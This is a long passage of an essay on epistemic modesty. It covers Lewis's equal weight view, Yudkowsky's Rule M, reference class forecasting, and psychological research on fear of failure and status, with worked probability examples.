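| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Christianity is only one of many possible forms of theism, and historians' views count against it |
| Someone has achieved cold fusion | 1 in 100,000 | Scientists overwhelmingly reject it, and its supporters seem less reliable |
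| Extrasensory perception exists | 1 in 1,000,000 | Nearly all scientists reject it, and its researchers have a poor record |

None of these is absurd, but they take a lot of judgment. Lewis largely discounts the billions of people who believe in God because they didn't reach that belief independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, because believers are more likely to enter that field. If a third of the theists he does count were convinced Christians, a simple average would put the probability of the resurrection at about 0.03, more than six times his figure. He might be right to go lower, but he does so partly by reasoning about how many possible religions there are, which is an argument about religion rather than a survey of opinion.

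The figure for cold fusion also depends on how he combines opinions. Imagine that 999 scientists each give it a one in a million chance and one gives it 90%. The average of their credences is about 0.0009, nearly all of it due to a single person. Averaging the logarithms of their odds instead gives about one in a million. The two methods nearly agree for Adam and Beatrice, at 0.60 and 0.62, but they differ by a factor of almost 900 for cold fusion. Beckstead had noticed that simple averages give cranks too much influence, but modesty by itself doesn't determine which method to use.

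### Should a modest person be modest about modesty?

Few people accept strong modesty. On Lewis's reading, only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement favour large compromises. A modest person who defers to the majority would therefore have to give up modesty. Finney had earlier faced the same problem and made an exception for the principle of modesty itself.

Lewis suggests that some philosophers may only mean that people have a right to keep their views, not that keeping them makes people more accurate. He adds that other theories have similar trouble. Someone who gives disagreement only a little weight will find that many people give it none, which is a reason to give it less weight, and so on. The only position that clearly avoids this problem is to ignore disagreement altogether, even when all the neighbours put their bins out on a different day. So he makes an exception,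 which he admits is inelegant. His defence is fair, because a rule can be accurate even if most people reject it. But once he has trusted his own reasoning against most specialists on this question, he can't say that doing so is always a mistake.

The November 2017 blog post *Epistemic modesty* independently made the argument about peers, then raised a further problem. Your method of reasoning might be flawed, so you should be a little less confident than it recommends. But the adjusted method might be flawed too, so you should adjust again, and there is no obvious place to stop. If each round moved you a tenth of the way to 0.5, a credence of 0.9 would fall to 0.86, then to about 0.82, and keep falling towards 0.5.

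If each adjustment were half the size of the one before, the same credence would never fall below about 0.82. The post considers this solution but doubts that it works, because meeting a single peer who confidently disagrees can require a very large change. That change is a response to the peer's disagreement, though, and repeating the general worry that you might be wrong doesn't add another peer. The regress is therefore a greater danger to people who keep doubting themselves in private than to people who move towards the actual opinions of others.

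### Choosing whom to defer to

Anyone who defers to experts has to decide who the experts are. Lewis describes a person in the early 1940s who wants to know whether anyone will build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, the person has to recognise that the question is really about physics. Lewis accepts that everyone has to start with some judgments of their own about who knows what.

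Lewis thinks you can still defer when groups of experts disagree. You can ask whether specialists in explosives changed their minds after talking to physicists, or what a third party that could consult both groups, such as the American or German government, decided. You can also work out which considerations matter and ask different experts about each. Astronomers who dismissed space travel might have known what speed a rocket had to reach, but rocket engineers knew better whether anyone could build one. Lewis admits that each of these choices gives you another chance to reach the answer you wanted. If you can't tell which group is more reliable, he advises having little confidence in any answer.

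Choosing an expert usually takes less knowledge than answering the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks a novice can use five kinds of evidence: how experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with them, what qualifications they have, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Only the first requires a novice to follow the technical arguments. But the other four can conflict, as they do on whether God exists, and the novice then has to weigh them without an expert's help.

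### Who would discover anything?

If everybody only deferred, nobody would find new evidence or notice when the experts were wrong. Deference can also distort the consensus itself. Suppose Adam independently arrives at a probability of 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 0.4. The average of the three opinions is about 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 after hearing Adam's opinion, and reports only that figure, Charlie will calculate an average of 0.6 because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

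Lewis's remedy is his distinction between a credence "by my lights" and a credence "all things considered". Beatrice's would be 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Other people should use the first number when they combine opinions, and she should use the second when she bets.

In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust uses a jury to explain why a group needs its members to keep their own views. Ninety-nine jurors see the same evidence, vote without discussing it, and follow the majority. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so each juror ought to trust the majority more than herself. But if one juror formed an opinion and the other 98 copied it, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Daoust concludes that a juror may reasonably keep using her own way of judging evidence even though she knows the group's is better,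 because the group's accuracy depends on her doing so.

The jurors' errors have to be independent for the group to do this well, as with the guesses about the jar. Keeping two credences also requires care in public, because someone who argues for a claim at 0.8 and bets on it at 0.6 can look insincere, and anyone who hears only the 0.8 may take it for the person's final opinion and defer to it.

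## The attack on modesty as a rule of reasoning, 2017

Yudkowsky had admitted in 2006 that he couldn't fully explain where the argument for modesty goes wrong. He tried again in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published a few weeks after Lewis's essay. By then he thought modest people were relying on an unstated rule, so he wrote the rule down and tried to show that nobody could follow it.

Yudkowsky had earlier asked a defender of modesty to state the view formally. The defender compared each brain to a box that receives signals and turns them into opinions. Everyone got their box at random, the defender argued, so nobody should begin by assuming that theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't begun by assuming it. He said he had studied probability theory, noticed when other people broke its rules, and practised giving up beliefs he had invested a lot in, so he expected to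 do somewhat better than people who had made no such effort. Defenders of modesty usually reply that any crackpot could say the same about their own favourite methods.

### Rule M

Yudkowsky calls the principle behind this reply Rule M, for modesty. Under this rule, you should judge your reliability only by how reliable people in some broad class are, and ignore whatever sets you apart within it. His main example is the class of people who think their way of finding the truth is better than most people's. One of them trusts the Bible, another trusts the words of Muhammad, and a third trusts Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a credence on new evidence. Nearly all of them think they are unlike the others. If 30% of the class are reliable, then under Rule M each member should have a credence of 0.3 in being reliable, and the third person is not allowed to consider how reliable users of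 Bayes's rule are.

His basic objection is that this throws away evidence. Probability theory requires people to use everything they know. According to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, someone who knows three facts shouldn't ignore one because they dislike the conclusion it supports. If you know which methods you use, your estimate of your own accuracy should depend on them.

Yudkowsky then presented two of his earlier examples as consequences of Rule M. One was a real superintelligence that has to decide whether it is deluded, like everyone before it who believed they were a superintelligence. It would remember engineers building it and training it on data. Rule M would require it to disregard those memories, because psychiatric patients also have special stories about their origins, and to conclude that it was a patient too.

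The other example is sleep. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers usually think they are awake. Yudkowsky says that anyone following Rule M should therefore be about 33% sure they are asleep right now. His figure is too high, because people in dreamless sleep don't think they are awake. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day and dreams for two is dreaming for about 11% of the time when they might think they are awake. But 11% is still far too high for someone sitting up and reading. He adds that he can use evidence to work out that he isn't a rock, even though a rock couldn't use evidence to work out that it is one.

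These examples refute Rule M as a universal rule. They offer weaker support for disagreeing with economists, because a contrarian, unlike a superintelligence, usually can't prove their abilities to doubters.

In his last objection, Yudkowsky asked the defender who had proposed the boxes why he didn't believe in God, given that most people's boxes favored belief. Averaging everyone's opinion might give a credence of about 0.8. The defender answered, "No. Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same about the accounts of quantum mechanics that he rejected. The lack of a majority religion doesn't distinguish the two cases, because no single account of quantum mechanics clearly has a majority of physicists either.

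This is harder to answer than the examples about sleep and superintelligence, because it applies to people who would never accept Rule M in full. Once they reject the majority's opinion on one subject, they are using their own judgment about when to defer, and they need some way to tell good uses of that judgment from bad ones.

### What if a crank said the same thing?

After Yudkowsky defended disagreeing with experts who seemed to be getting things badly wrong, someone asked him, "But then what do you say to the Republican?" The worry was that people with foolish opinions would also feel entitled to disagree with experts. Yudkowsky replied with Flon's Law, a saying among programmers that it will never be the least bit difficult to write bad code in any programming language. A designer who tries to make bad code impossible will fail, and probably won't produce a good language either. He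 thinks the same is true of advice about reasoning. People have to interpret advice, so a determined crank can always misuse it, and a crank can also ignore a rule of modesty.

He is right that no rule can restrain people who don't want to follow it. But defenders of modesty are mostly advising readers who fear they might be cranks without knowing it, and those readers may well follow the advice. It is useful for them to ask how often cranks actually give the same reasons they do, since almost anyone could give any reason. Yudkowsky remarks that a real crank wouldn't give a long explanation of why it is all right to trust one's own reasoning. If so, giving one is some evidence of not being a crank, though it would stop being evidence if cranks learned to do it.

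Scott Alexander's *Book Review* gives an example of people who fail this test. Three patients in a hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, each believed that he was Christ and could see that the other two were deluded. Alexander imagines one of them saying his case is different because the archangel Gabriel told him he was Christ. Another answers that hearing voices is a common symptom, whereas he saw the Holy Spirit descend as a dove. Both differences are real, but neither is evidence that the man is Christ rather than deluded.

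### Which facts about yourself count

Bayes's rule shows how much such a difference should matter. Suppose about 30% of people who feel as sure as you do about some subject are reliable on it, so your credence that you are reliable is 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. If you have a trait that is four times as common among reliable people as among unreliable ones, your odds become 12 to 7, a credence of 0.63. If the trait is equally common in both groups, your credence stays at 0.3. Following Rule M amounts to assuming that every trait is equally common in both groups.

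The disagreement is therefore about which traits are more common among reliable people, and by how much. The frequencies below are invented to show how differently various facts could affect the same starting credence. The row on bets assumes that reliable people win 60% of their even-odds bets and unreliable people win 40%.

| Fact about you | How common among the reliable | How common among the unreliable | Credence that you are reliable |
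|---|---|---|---|
| You passed a test of calibration | 80% | 20% | 0.63 |
| You failed the test | 20% | 80% | 0.10 |
| You won exactly seven of ten bets | 21% | 4% | 0.68 |
| You have read about bias | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |

Someone who takes the test has to be willing to lower their probability from 0.3 to 0.10 if they fail. With these figures, they have a 38% chance of passing, and the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.3. A trivia test may also reveal little about a person's judgment on monetary policy.

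Betting records have a related weakness. In the comments on Lewis's essay, a reader notes that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all his bets and almost always takes the consensus side. His record is good evidence that he is reliable, but it mostly supports deferring to the consensus. To justify disagreeing with experts, a person needs a good record of bets against them. The same reader quotes Yudkowsky on his own "amazing bet-losing capability".

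Yudkowsky's main evidence about his own reasoning was that he had studied bias and trained himself to avoid it. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson accepts that knowing Bayes's rule or practising ways to avoid bias might be signs of a better reasoner, but he sees no evidence that the effect is large enough to justify the disagreements Yudkowsky recommends. Other signs might matter more, such as experience in the field, which Yudkowsky often lacks.

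In an essay that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the standard he has to meet isn't very high. In many experiments on bias, around 10% of undergraduates don't show the bias, and he thinks that with practice he could be as free of overconfidence as they are. This is quite plausible, and a calibration test could confirm it, but the test wouldn't show whether the skill carries over from laboratory questions to disputes between economists.

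Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky is really relying on a different trait, that he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. Hanson points out that people on many sides of many disputes say this about themselves. Some of them must be right, but if nearly everyone makes this claim, it is almost no evidence that a particular person is right.

The same calculation, used carefully, can support modesty. Alexander's father used to come out of every time-share sales presentation convinced that he should buy one. His family would remind him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, and he would answer that the salespeople had told him theirs had no hidden problems. Eventually he accepted that he was probably typical of the people who find these presentations convincing, and didn't buy. He was right to ignore how good the offer sounded, and he didn't need Rule M to see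 this, because skilled salespeople can make a presentation about equally convincing whether the offer is good or bad.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would start taking modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others and "accomplishing great deeds through the strength of their diffidence". Alexander calls this an artificial standard because modesty is meant to keep people from hurting themselves. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that the harm from timidity is hard to see because it consists of things people never attempt, but the losses that modesty prevents, such as the money Alexander's father didn't lose, are just as hard to see.

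Alexander grants that most of the book's readers probably reason better than average. But he compares its advice to a financial guide, addressed only to Warren Buffett, that tells people to buy lots of shares because they are great at investing. Such advice may suit the person it is addressed to, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether they are that person.

### Learning to defer to a colleague

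Yudkowsky's alternative to Rule M starts from how he would design a brain he knew would be flawed. He would have it spend most of its time on the problem itself and some predicting how accurate it and other people are. It would then compare those predictions with what happened and correct them. He recommends judging your own failings by the same standard as other people's, without assuming that both sides are equally likely to be wrong. If you made excuses for your beliefs last Tuesday, you should expect to do it again this Tuesday, just as you would expect it of someone else.

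He also thinks you should sometimes let another person decide which of you is reasoning better, if you have strong evidence that they are good at it. He learned this from a disagreement with Anna Salamon, a colleague who later headed the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning time or money they can't get back. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local LessWrong groups. Salamon wanted to find volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He explained that he expected an improvised session to fail and didn't expect to learn much from the failure. She understood his reasons but still disagreed.

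Yudkowsky went ahead, and the script took about two months. When an experienced group leader tried it, it failed miserably by his standards. He concluded that he should never carefully prepare anything he could improvise and test immediately, and that Salamon's plan of training teachers at central workshops was better. He was surprised that he had considered which of them was more likely to be right in such a situation, picked himself, and been wrong. After that he hesitated to disagree with Salamon once she had heard his reasons.

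Yudkowsky came to treat the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a similar way. He had been confident that Bostrom was wasting his time in universities, until Bostrom founded a research institute there that did interesting work. Yudkowsky still doubts that it is useful to study AI systems that only answer questions, but he occasionally reconsiders because Bostrom thinks such work may matter.

Yudkowsky argues that modesty wouldn't have helped him with the script. Salamon wasn't a majority or a recognised authority, and an outsider comparing their records at the time would have trusted him over her. This is a good reply to people who defer to majorities or to the most impressive record, but a weaker one to the equal weight view, because if he had treated Salamon as a peer, he would probably have tried a session early on.

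He could see without deferring to her that a session was worth trying. If writing the script takes forty days and improvising a session takes one, the session is worth holding as long as it has more than a one in forty chance of making the script unnecessary.

The case shows that Yudkowsky's approach can lead him to defer as well as to trust himself. It also shows how much the approach depends on clear results. He had misjudged whose reasoning was better, and he found out only because the script failed in front of him. He might have made the same mistake about consciousness or quantum mechanics for decades without finding out. One failure is also weak evidence for a lasting policy, and he says that he hadn't kept track of which of them was right more often in their other disagreements.

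### Theories and past cases

Some people who would never defend Rule M still distrust their own theories in a way that Yudkowsky considers harmful. In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes three conversations with such people, and warns that his account is unfair and biased. In one, he asked to see the designs of some AI experiments before the results, so that he could record his predictions. A MIRI supporter objected, and Yudkowsky came to suspect that the supporter took "making a prediction" to mean refusing to look at the experiment. Recording a prediction makes it harder to explain away a bad result. One reader adds that people can learn how well calibrated they are by making a prediction every time they are about to look something up.

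In another conversation, a startup founder wanted to release a basic version of a web application to users as early as possible. Yudkowsky predicted the users wouldn't want it, because it wasn't yet the best available tool for any task they had. The founder thought such predictions were of little use. When the users didn't want it, the founder was disheartened. Yudkowsky thought the founder had learned very little from a result he had predicted.

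The third conversation was with a founder whose product Yudkowsky disguises as "snowshoes". The founder didn't expect his company to outgrow the average company in a related industry, "flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products for quite different purposes, and asked how many people would be better off with the new snowshoes. This seemed too much like fantasy to the founder. Yudkowsky thought a company needs some theory of who will buy its product and why, even to become average.

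The average size of similar companies is still a sensible first estimate, and using it doesn't prevent anyone from counting possible customers. Yudkowsky also concedes that most people who try to build such theories will produce bad ones. He would rather see twenty aspiring rationalists fail painfully until one develops the skill than have nobody develop it.

Good evidence supports the outside view on familiar tasks. The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group to describe their Christmas shopping plans in detail, and this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only when they would finish, said four days before. Both groups finished about three days before on average. In a similar study, students expected to complete an assignment ten days early but completed it one day early. They said they had completed earlier assignments one day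 early too. For large construction projects, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concludes that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. But it acknowledges that forecasts based on past projects may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for shopping and homework. He compares it to drawing balls from a barrel. If you have learned from a dozen draws what is in the barrel, you can predict the next one without knowing how the balls got there. He thinks the outside view works only if the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to one another and has the same causes.

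Even a long run of similar cases can mislead someone who has no theory of what produced them. In a later dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky invents a financier named Bernie Bankman, who has paid back all his early investors. Someone who looks only at that record will expect him to pay the next ones, but a swindler would also pay back early investors to attract more money. Because the payments are about as likely from a swindler as from an honest financier, they do little to show whether Bankman is honest.

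### Choosing a reference class

People may disagree about which earlier cases a new technology resembles. A LessWrong user called taw had raised this problem in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009) and applied it to AI in a second post in 2010. taw argued that the outside view is far more reliable than thinking about the details of a case, and that by this standard many of the community's beliefs were almost certainly false. taw grouped belief in a "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by AI, with all earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, and belief in superhuman AI with beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. According to taw, both classes had a success rate of 0%.

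Readers quickly proposed other classes. One said that the Industrial Revolution really had brought a new world. Another suggested the class of shocking things people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and to the point when human minds began designing things that evolution hadn't. Hanson compared it to the invention of farming, after which the economy grew much faster. From such changes he predicted that the next one might make the economy double every week or two.

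Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". With a hundred classes to choose from, people can pick one that gives the answer they already believe, then declare that no further argument is needed. He preferred to reason about what would cause an AI to improve itself, even if this gave only weak and vague predictions. One reader replied that Yudkowsky was also choosing a class that favored his side, because he put AI among the things that people understand best by discussing the details. In his review of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Peter McCluskey thought Yudkowsky went "a bit overboard" in attacking the outside view. McCluskey thought the complaint about reference class tennis suggested that Yudkowsky was overconfident about his opponents.

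Philosophers had long known about this difficulty. Any single event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of it. The paper argues that this isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models, and different models will naturally give different answers. That removes the question of which probability is true, but a forecaster still has to choose a model.

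Choosing only the closest matches doesn't solve the problem either. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) warns that a class of extremely similar cases may be too small to be informative. If a founder finds four nearly identical companies and one of them succeeded, the success rate looks like 25%. But even if the true rate were 10%, at least one of the four would succeed about a third of the time.

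A forecaster can combine several reference classes instead of choosing one. Suppose the class of failed prophecies gives a prediction about AI a 0.1% chance of coming true, and the class of technologies that sceptics once called impossible gives it 20%. Someone who weights the two classes equally would get about 10%. Someone who gives the prophecies nine times as much weight would still get about 2%, twenty times the figure from the prophecies alone. To defend a figure near zero, taw would have to show that the more favourable class is almost irrelevant, which requires an argument about AI.

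taw's 0% also depends on how many separate cases there were. If you begin by treating every success rate as equally likely, and then see twenty independent failures and no successes, the chance that the next case succeeds is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. One reader suggested collecting a proper list of old long-range predictions about science and technology and checking how many came true. This would be much better evidence than either side had.

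### Does Rule M describe Lewis?

Lewis doesn't follow Rule M. He gives more weight to people who know more or have better records, and less to people who copied their opinions from others. On his approach, a superintelligence that could demonstrate its abilities would count for far more than a psychiatric patient. He also doesn't average in the world's believers, which is how he arrived at a credence of only 0.1 in God. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that modest people usually stop widening the class at something like the people who have studied the subject, rather than including everyone with an opinion.

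Part of Rule M survives in Lewis's reluctance to demote peers for disagreeing with him. In the comments on his essay, Halstead brought up supervaluationism, the theory that a sentence containing a vague word such as "heap" is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. Halstead thought the theory extremely implausible and believed he could explain what was wrong with it, so he didn't regard its supporters as his peers on this question. Lewis answered that if most specialists accepted the theory, Halstead should accept it too, even though it seemed false to him. Lewis argued that people who demote their peers over a disagreement do worse as a group than people who become less sure of their own reasons. He gave the example of a crackpot who thinks there are no more real numbers than whole numbers and concludes that mathematicians are fools.

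This argues from a broad class without considering whether Halstead's particular reasons are good. But mathematicians also dismiss the crackpot because he disagrees with them, and they are right to, since they have a proof that anyone with the training can check.

Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that people often can't tell who their peers are without studying the question itself. His example was the many-worlds account of quantum mechanics. If physicists disagree, each side probably has some good arguments, so someone who has heard only one side should find out what the other side knows. Shulman found that the opponents of many-worlds didn't claim to have any obscure arguments that he had missed. Some of the rival accounts amounted to many-worlds under another name, and others left open whether the unobserved branches exist, so physicists disagreed less than a count of their opinions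 would suggest. He thought Yudkowsky had checked the other side's arguments well enough on quantum mechanics but not on nutrition.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, doubted that he and Lewis disagreed about how ideal reasoners would behave. He listed several practical questions that divided them, such as how often institutions fail badly and whether overconfidence or underconfidence is the bigger problem among effective altruists. Lewis reduced the case against modesty to two claims: that expert groups go wrong often enough for a careful outsider to do better in a fair number of cases, and that outsiders can reliably tell which cases those are.

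Both claims matter. Suppose experts are wrong in 20% of yes-or-no disputes, and an outsider notices 70% of their errors but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the cases where they are right. When she thinks they are wrong, the chance that she is correct is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47.

She is much better than chance at spotting errors, but she should still lean slightly towards the experts. If she cut her false alarm rate to 5%, the figure would rise to 0.78.

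Bensinger thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very good record of such judgments. Lewis saw one big success, on AI, and little else. He also said that specialists in subjects such as free will and animal consciousness tended to find the community's arguments unsophisticated. Another commenter said this didn't match their experience of talking to physicists. Shulman credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions fail. If an outsider with the first set of skills above made that mistake, and assumed that experts were wrong in 40% of disputes when the true figure was 20%, she would put her chance of being correct at 0.70 instead of 0.47.

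## Fear of failure and social status as explanations of modesty

Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that modesty fails as a rule of reasoning, and in the next chapter he asks why people find it attractive. He suspects that they are drawn to it by a fear of failure out of proportion to the consequences, and by an urge to put down people who claim more status than they have. He warns that people differ and that some readers won't recognise either feeling in themselves.

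Yudkowsky deliberately left this explanation until after the logical argument. He says that even someone refuting the idea that the Sun orbits the Earth should give the evidence first and only then discuss the biases of those who believed it. People can hold a true belief for a bad reason, and his example is market efficiency. Someone who hears that they can't outguess share prices, however good their reasons, may suspect that they are being told to respect a powerful authority. He thinks the suspicion is reasonable, because before modern markets nearly every claim of that kind was a mistake or a lie. But the claim about share prices is true of heavily traded shares over short periods, and a sceptic who learned how traders set prices would see why.

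The same caution applies to his account of modesty. If people would find modesty appealing whether or not it was correct, its popularity is poor evidence for it, but that does not weaken Lewis's argument about Adam and Beatrice.

### Anxious underconfidence

Yudkowsky had just talked with someone who wanted a job at a startup to prepare for founding one. This person had written programs in every previous job but wouldn't call themselves a programmer. They thought they needed three months of study, or perhaps a training course, before an interview like Google's. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview before making any complicated plans.

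He calls the feeling behind such plans "anxious underconfidence" and compares it to social anxiety, in which people dread a party far more than any likely embarrassment would justify. He once met someone who preferred physics but was training as a nurse because they were sure they could succeed at nursing. He tells people like this that if they can't remember failing at anything in the past six months, they are attempting things that are too easy. He thinks the same fear makes the outside view attractive. If many similar people have succeeded at something, nobody will call you stupid for trying it, even if you fail.

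The sign he looks for is that people predict their own failure but don't check the prediction, even when checking would take little effort and failing would do no real harm. One reader of his work recognised this in themselves. They had long considered leaving a job to pursue some creative ideas, but had never estimated the ideas' chances of success, because even estimating them honestly felt forbidden.

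Yudkowsky says that about 90% of the advice he gives in person on this subject is to be less underconfident and 10% is to be less overconfident, though he accepts that internet commenters are often overconfident. He reports the same ratio in person for men and women, and for people of high and low standing. But people who ask for advice are probably more hesitant than people who don't, and they may also talk more modestly to a well-known writer than to a friend.

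One critic thought overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. If half of a group is 90% confident that something is true and the other half is 90% confident that it is false, only half of the group is right. A supporter replied that Yudkowsky was describing committed rationalists and effective altruists, who might have the opposite problem from most people. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

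### Experiments on the fear of failing

Psychologists have good evidence that people overestimate how much others notice their embarrassments. Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had students walk into a room wearing a T-shirt picturing the singer Barry Manilow, which most found embarrassing. The students guessed that almost half of the people in the room would be able to name him, but only about a quarter could. In later experiments by Gilovich's group, people who failed at a task in public expected observers to judge them more harshly than the observers did. This fits the first half of Yudkowsky's account.

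It is less clear that fear of failure makes people aim low. In 1957 the psychologist John Atkinson suggested that people feel prouder of succeeding at a hard task and more ashamed of failing at an easy one. Suppose someone has a probability P of succeeding. If their pride in success is proportional to 1 − P and their shame at failure is proportional to P, the overall attraction of the task is

S × P(1 − P) − F × (1 − P)P = (S − F) × P(1 − P),

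where S is how much they care about success and F is how much they fear failure. For someone whose fear is stronger, the total is negative and is worst when P is 0.5. A task with a 10% chance of success is then no more frightening than one with a 90% chance, because nobody is ashamed of failing at something nearly impossible.

Atkinson and George Litwin tested the theory by letting male students throw rings at a peg from any distance up to fifteen feet. Students who cared about achievement and weren't very anxious about tests usually chose middle distances. The anxious students chose them less often but didn't avoid them entirely. If Atkinson was right, fear of failure could explain why someone chooses nursing over physics, but also why someone chooses a hopeless project. Yudkowsky's readers therefore have reason to ask whether an "impossible" problem attracts them partly because nobody would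 blame them for failing.

Research on impostor feelings, in which capable people secretly believe they are frauds, is also only partly helpful. In 2020 Dena Bravata and colleagues reviewed 62 studies with about 14,000 participants. The share with these feelings ranged from 9% to 82%, depending on the questionnaire and cutoff used. Some successful people clearly have such feelings, but the range is too wide to support a figure like Yudkowsky's 90%. The studies also don't show that people who feel like impostors defer more to experts about economics or physics.

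### Hero licences

Yudkowsky calls the second feeling "status regulation". Not everyone can have high status, so he thinks people evolved to resent anyone who takes more than their share. Putting such people down is effective only if they can't easily argue their way out of it. He thinks "who are you to disagree with the experts?" is popular partly because it works against almost any argument.

Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates this in *Hero Licensing* with an imaginary conversation that takes place in 2010, when he was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length story set in J. K. Rowling's world. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, asks how likely the story is to become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website and to have several other successes, all of which it had achieved by 2014. The younger Yudkowsky says about 10%.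 A fan called Pat Modesto is appalled and says 0.1% would be generous.

Pat assumes that 90% of the stories are bad and that 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. Pat accepts that Yudkowsky might reach the top tenth of those, which gives him one chance in 500, and then halves this to allow for better stories on other websites. Yudkowsky answers that he has already read the best-regarded stories. If he can see how good the competition is, he learns nothing more from the number of weaker stories. He is right about this, but he could still be wrong about how good his own unwritten book will be.

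Pat then has him list what must go right and assigns a probability to each item: 80% for keeping up his enthusiasm, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for matching the book in his head and 50% for learning as he goes. The product is 5%. Yudkowsky objects that the items aren't independent, since an enthusiastic author also writes faster, and that a book can succeed even if one item goes wrong. Anyone can get a low answer this way by adding items, since even ten items at 80% each multiply to only 11%.

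Pat demands to know what Yudkowsky has written that could justify 10%. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He had once assumed that people objected only to those who claimed credit before earning it, but he came to think that most people also object to the attempt itself, unless the person already has enough standing to be associated with that kind of success. Pat would give a respected author of such stories one chance in ten, and the novelist Neil Gaiman two in three. The stranger remarks that these figures closely follow each writer's respectability. But writers usually earn respect by writing well, so someone who cared only about skill might give similar figures.

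Pat thinks that making a useful contribution to AI alignment would be easier than writing the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction, because hardly anyone works on alignment. A second character, Maude Stevens, who doesn't know the fan community but takes AI seriously, finds this ridiculous. She argues first that other researchers already cover the problem, then that funders have studied it and found it unimportant, then that the funders are waiting for the right time. In Yudkowsky's account, she starts from the conclusion that an outsider can't have found an important neglected problem and invents facts to support it. People do reason like this, but a contrarian who keeps finding new reasons why the experts are wrong may be doing the same thing.

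The story's success does not strongly support Yudkowsky's judgment, because Pat is fictional and Yudkowsky admits that he made no such estimate in 2010. He worked out later what he would have said, already knowing the result. If both estimates had been real forecasts, the success would have favoured his judgment over Pat's by a factor of a hundred, since he gave it a probability a hundred times as high. One reader also noted that another Harry Potter story now has more reviews.

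Readers suggested kinder explanations of Pat's reaction. One imagined a party where Yudkowsky's grand plans draw attention away from authors who have finished good books. Pat can reasonably object to boasting in order to protect the credit those authors deserve, but this doesn't justify objecting to a private attempt.

Others questioned Yudkowsky's claim to be "status-blind", meaning that he lacks the emotion of status regulation, much as some people lack mental images. One reader asked what experiment could show that such an emotion exists. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had once written with awe about how intelligent and alive some business leaders seemed. This reader suspected that people stop noticing status when they agree with how others assign it. Yudkowsky concedes that he doesn't know what status regulation feels like, so his description of it needs support from elsewhere.

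### Does claiming too much get punished?

Experiments support part of his description. In 2008 the psychologists Cameron Anderson, Daniel Ames and Samuel Gosling found that people who overestimated their own standing in a group were liked less and paid less by the other members, who saw them as disruptive. Most people judged their own standing accurately, as one would expect if mistakes had bad consequences. Vera Hoorens and colleagues found that people react worse to someone who claims to be better than others than to someone who claims only to be good. Pat makes the same distinction, and wouldn't mind if Yudkowsky only wanted to write a decent story for fun.

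But overrating your ability can also raise your status. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies of how overconfidence affects status. In one, 242 business students marked the historical figures, events and books they recognised on a list that included invented names, such as "Queen Shaddock". Students who marked many of the invented names, and so claimed knowledge they couldn't have, had higher status in their project groups at the end of the term than the others. Overconfident people spoke more, and in a more confident tone, so they seemed competent. Anderson and colleagues also found that making people want status more made them more overconfident.

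Overconfident people don't always lose the status they gained when others discover their overconfidence. In 2013 Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore reported three studies in which groups learned how well their overconfident members had really done, and still viewed them positively. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found an exception in 2019. After seeing poor results, observers turned against people who had put their confidence into words, but they still preferred people who had shown it only through their manner to cautious people.

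These findings count against Yudkowsky's account if he means that pursuing status generally makes people modest, since it seems more likely to make them overrate themselves. His account can still be right if people want to claim more for themselves while stopping others from doing so, which would explain why someone recommends modesty to a rival but doesn't practise it. The critic who thought overconfidence was more common believed in strong modesty but admitted to not living by it, because employers and investors reward confidence.

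Tenney's exception matters especially to rationalists because they like to state explicit probabilities. A founder with a confident manner may keep investors' respect after failing, while someone who wrote down "90%" has left clear evidence of the mistake. This discourages both overconfident and underconfident people from stating probabilities, a habit that would help them become better calibrated.

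### Rewards for being a contrarian

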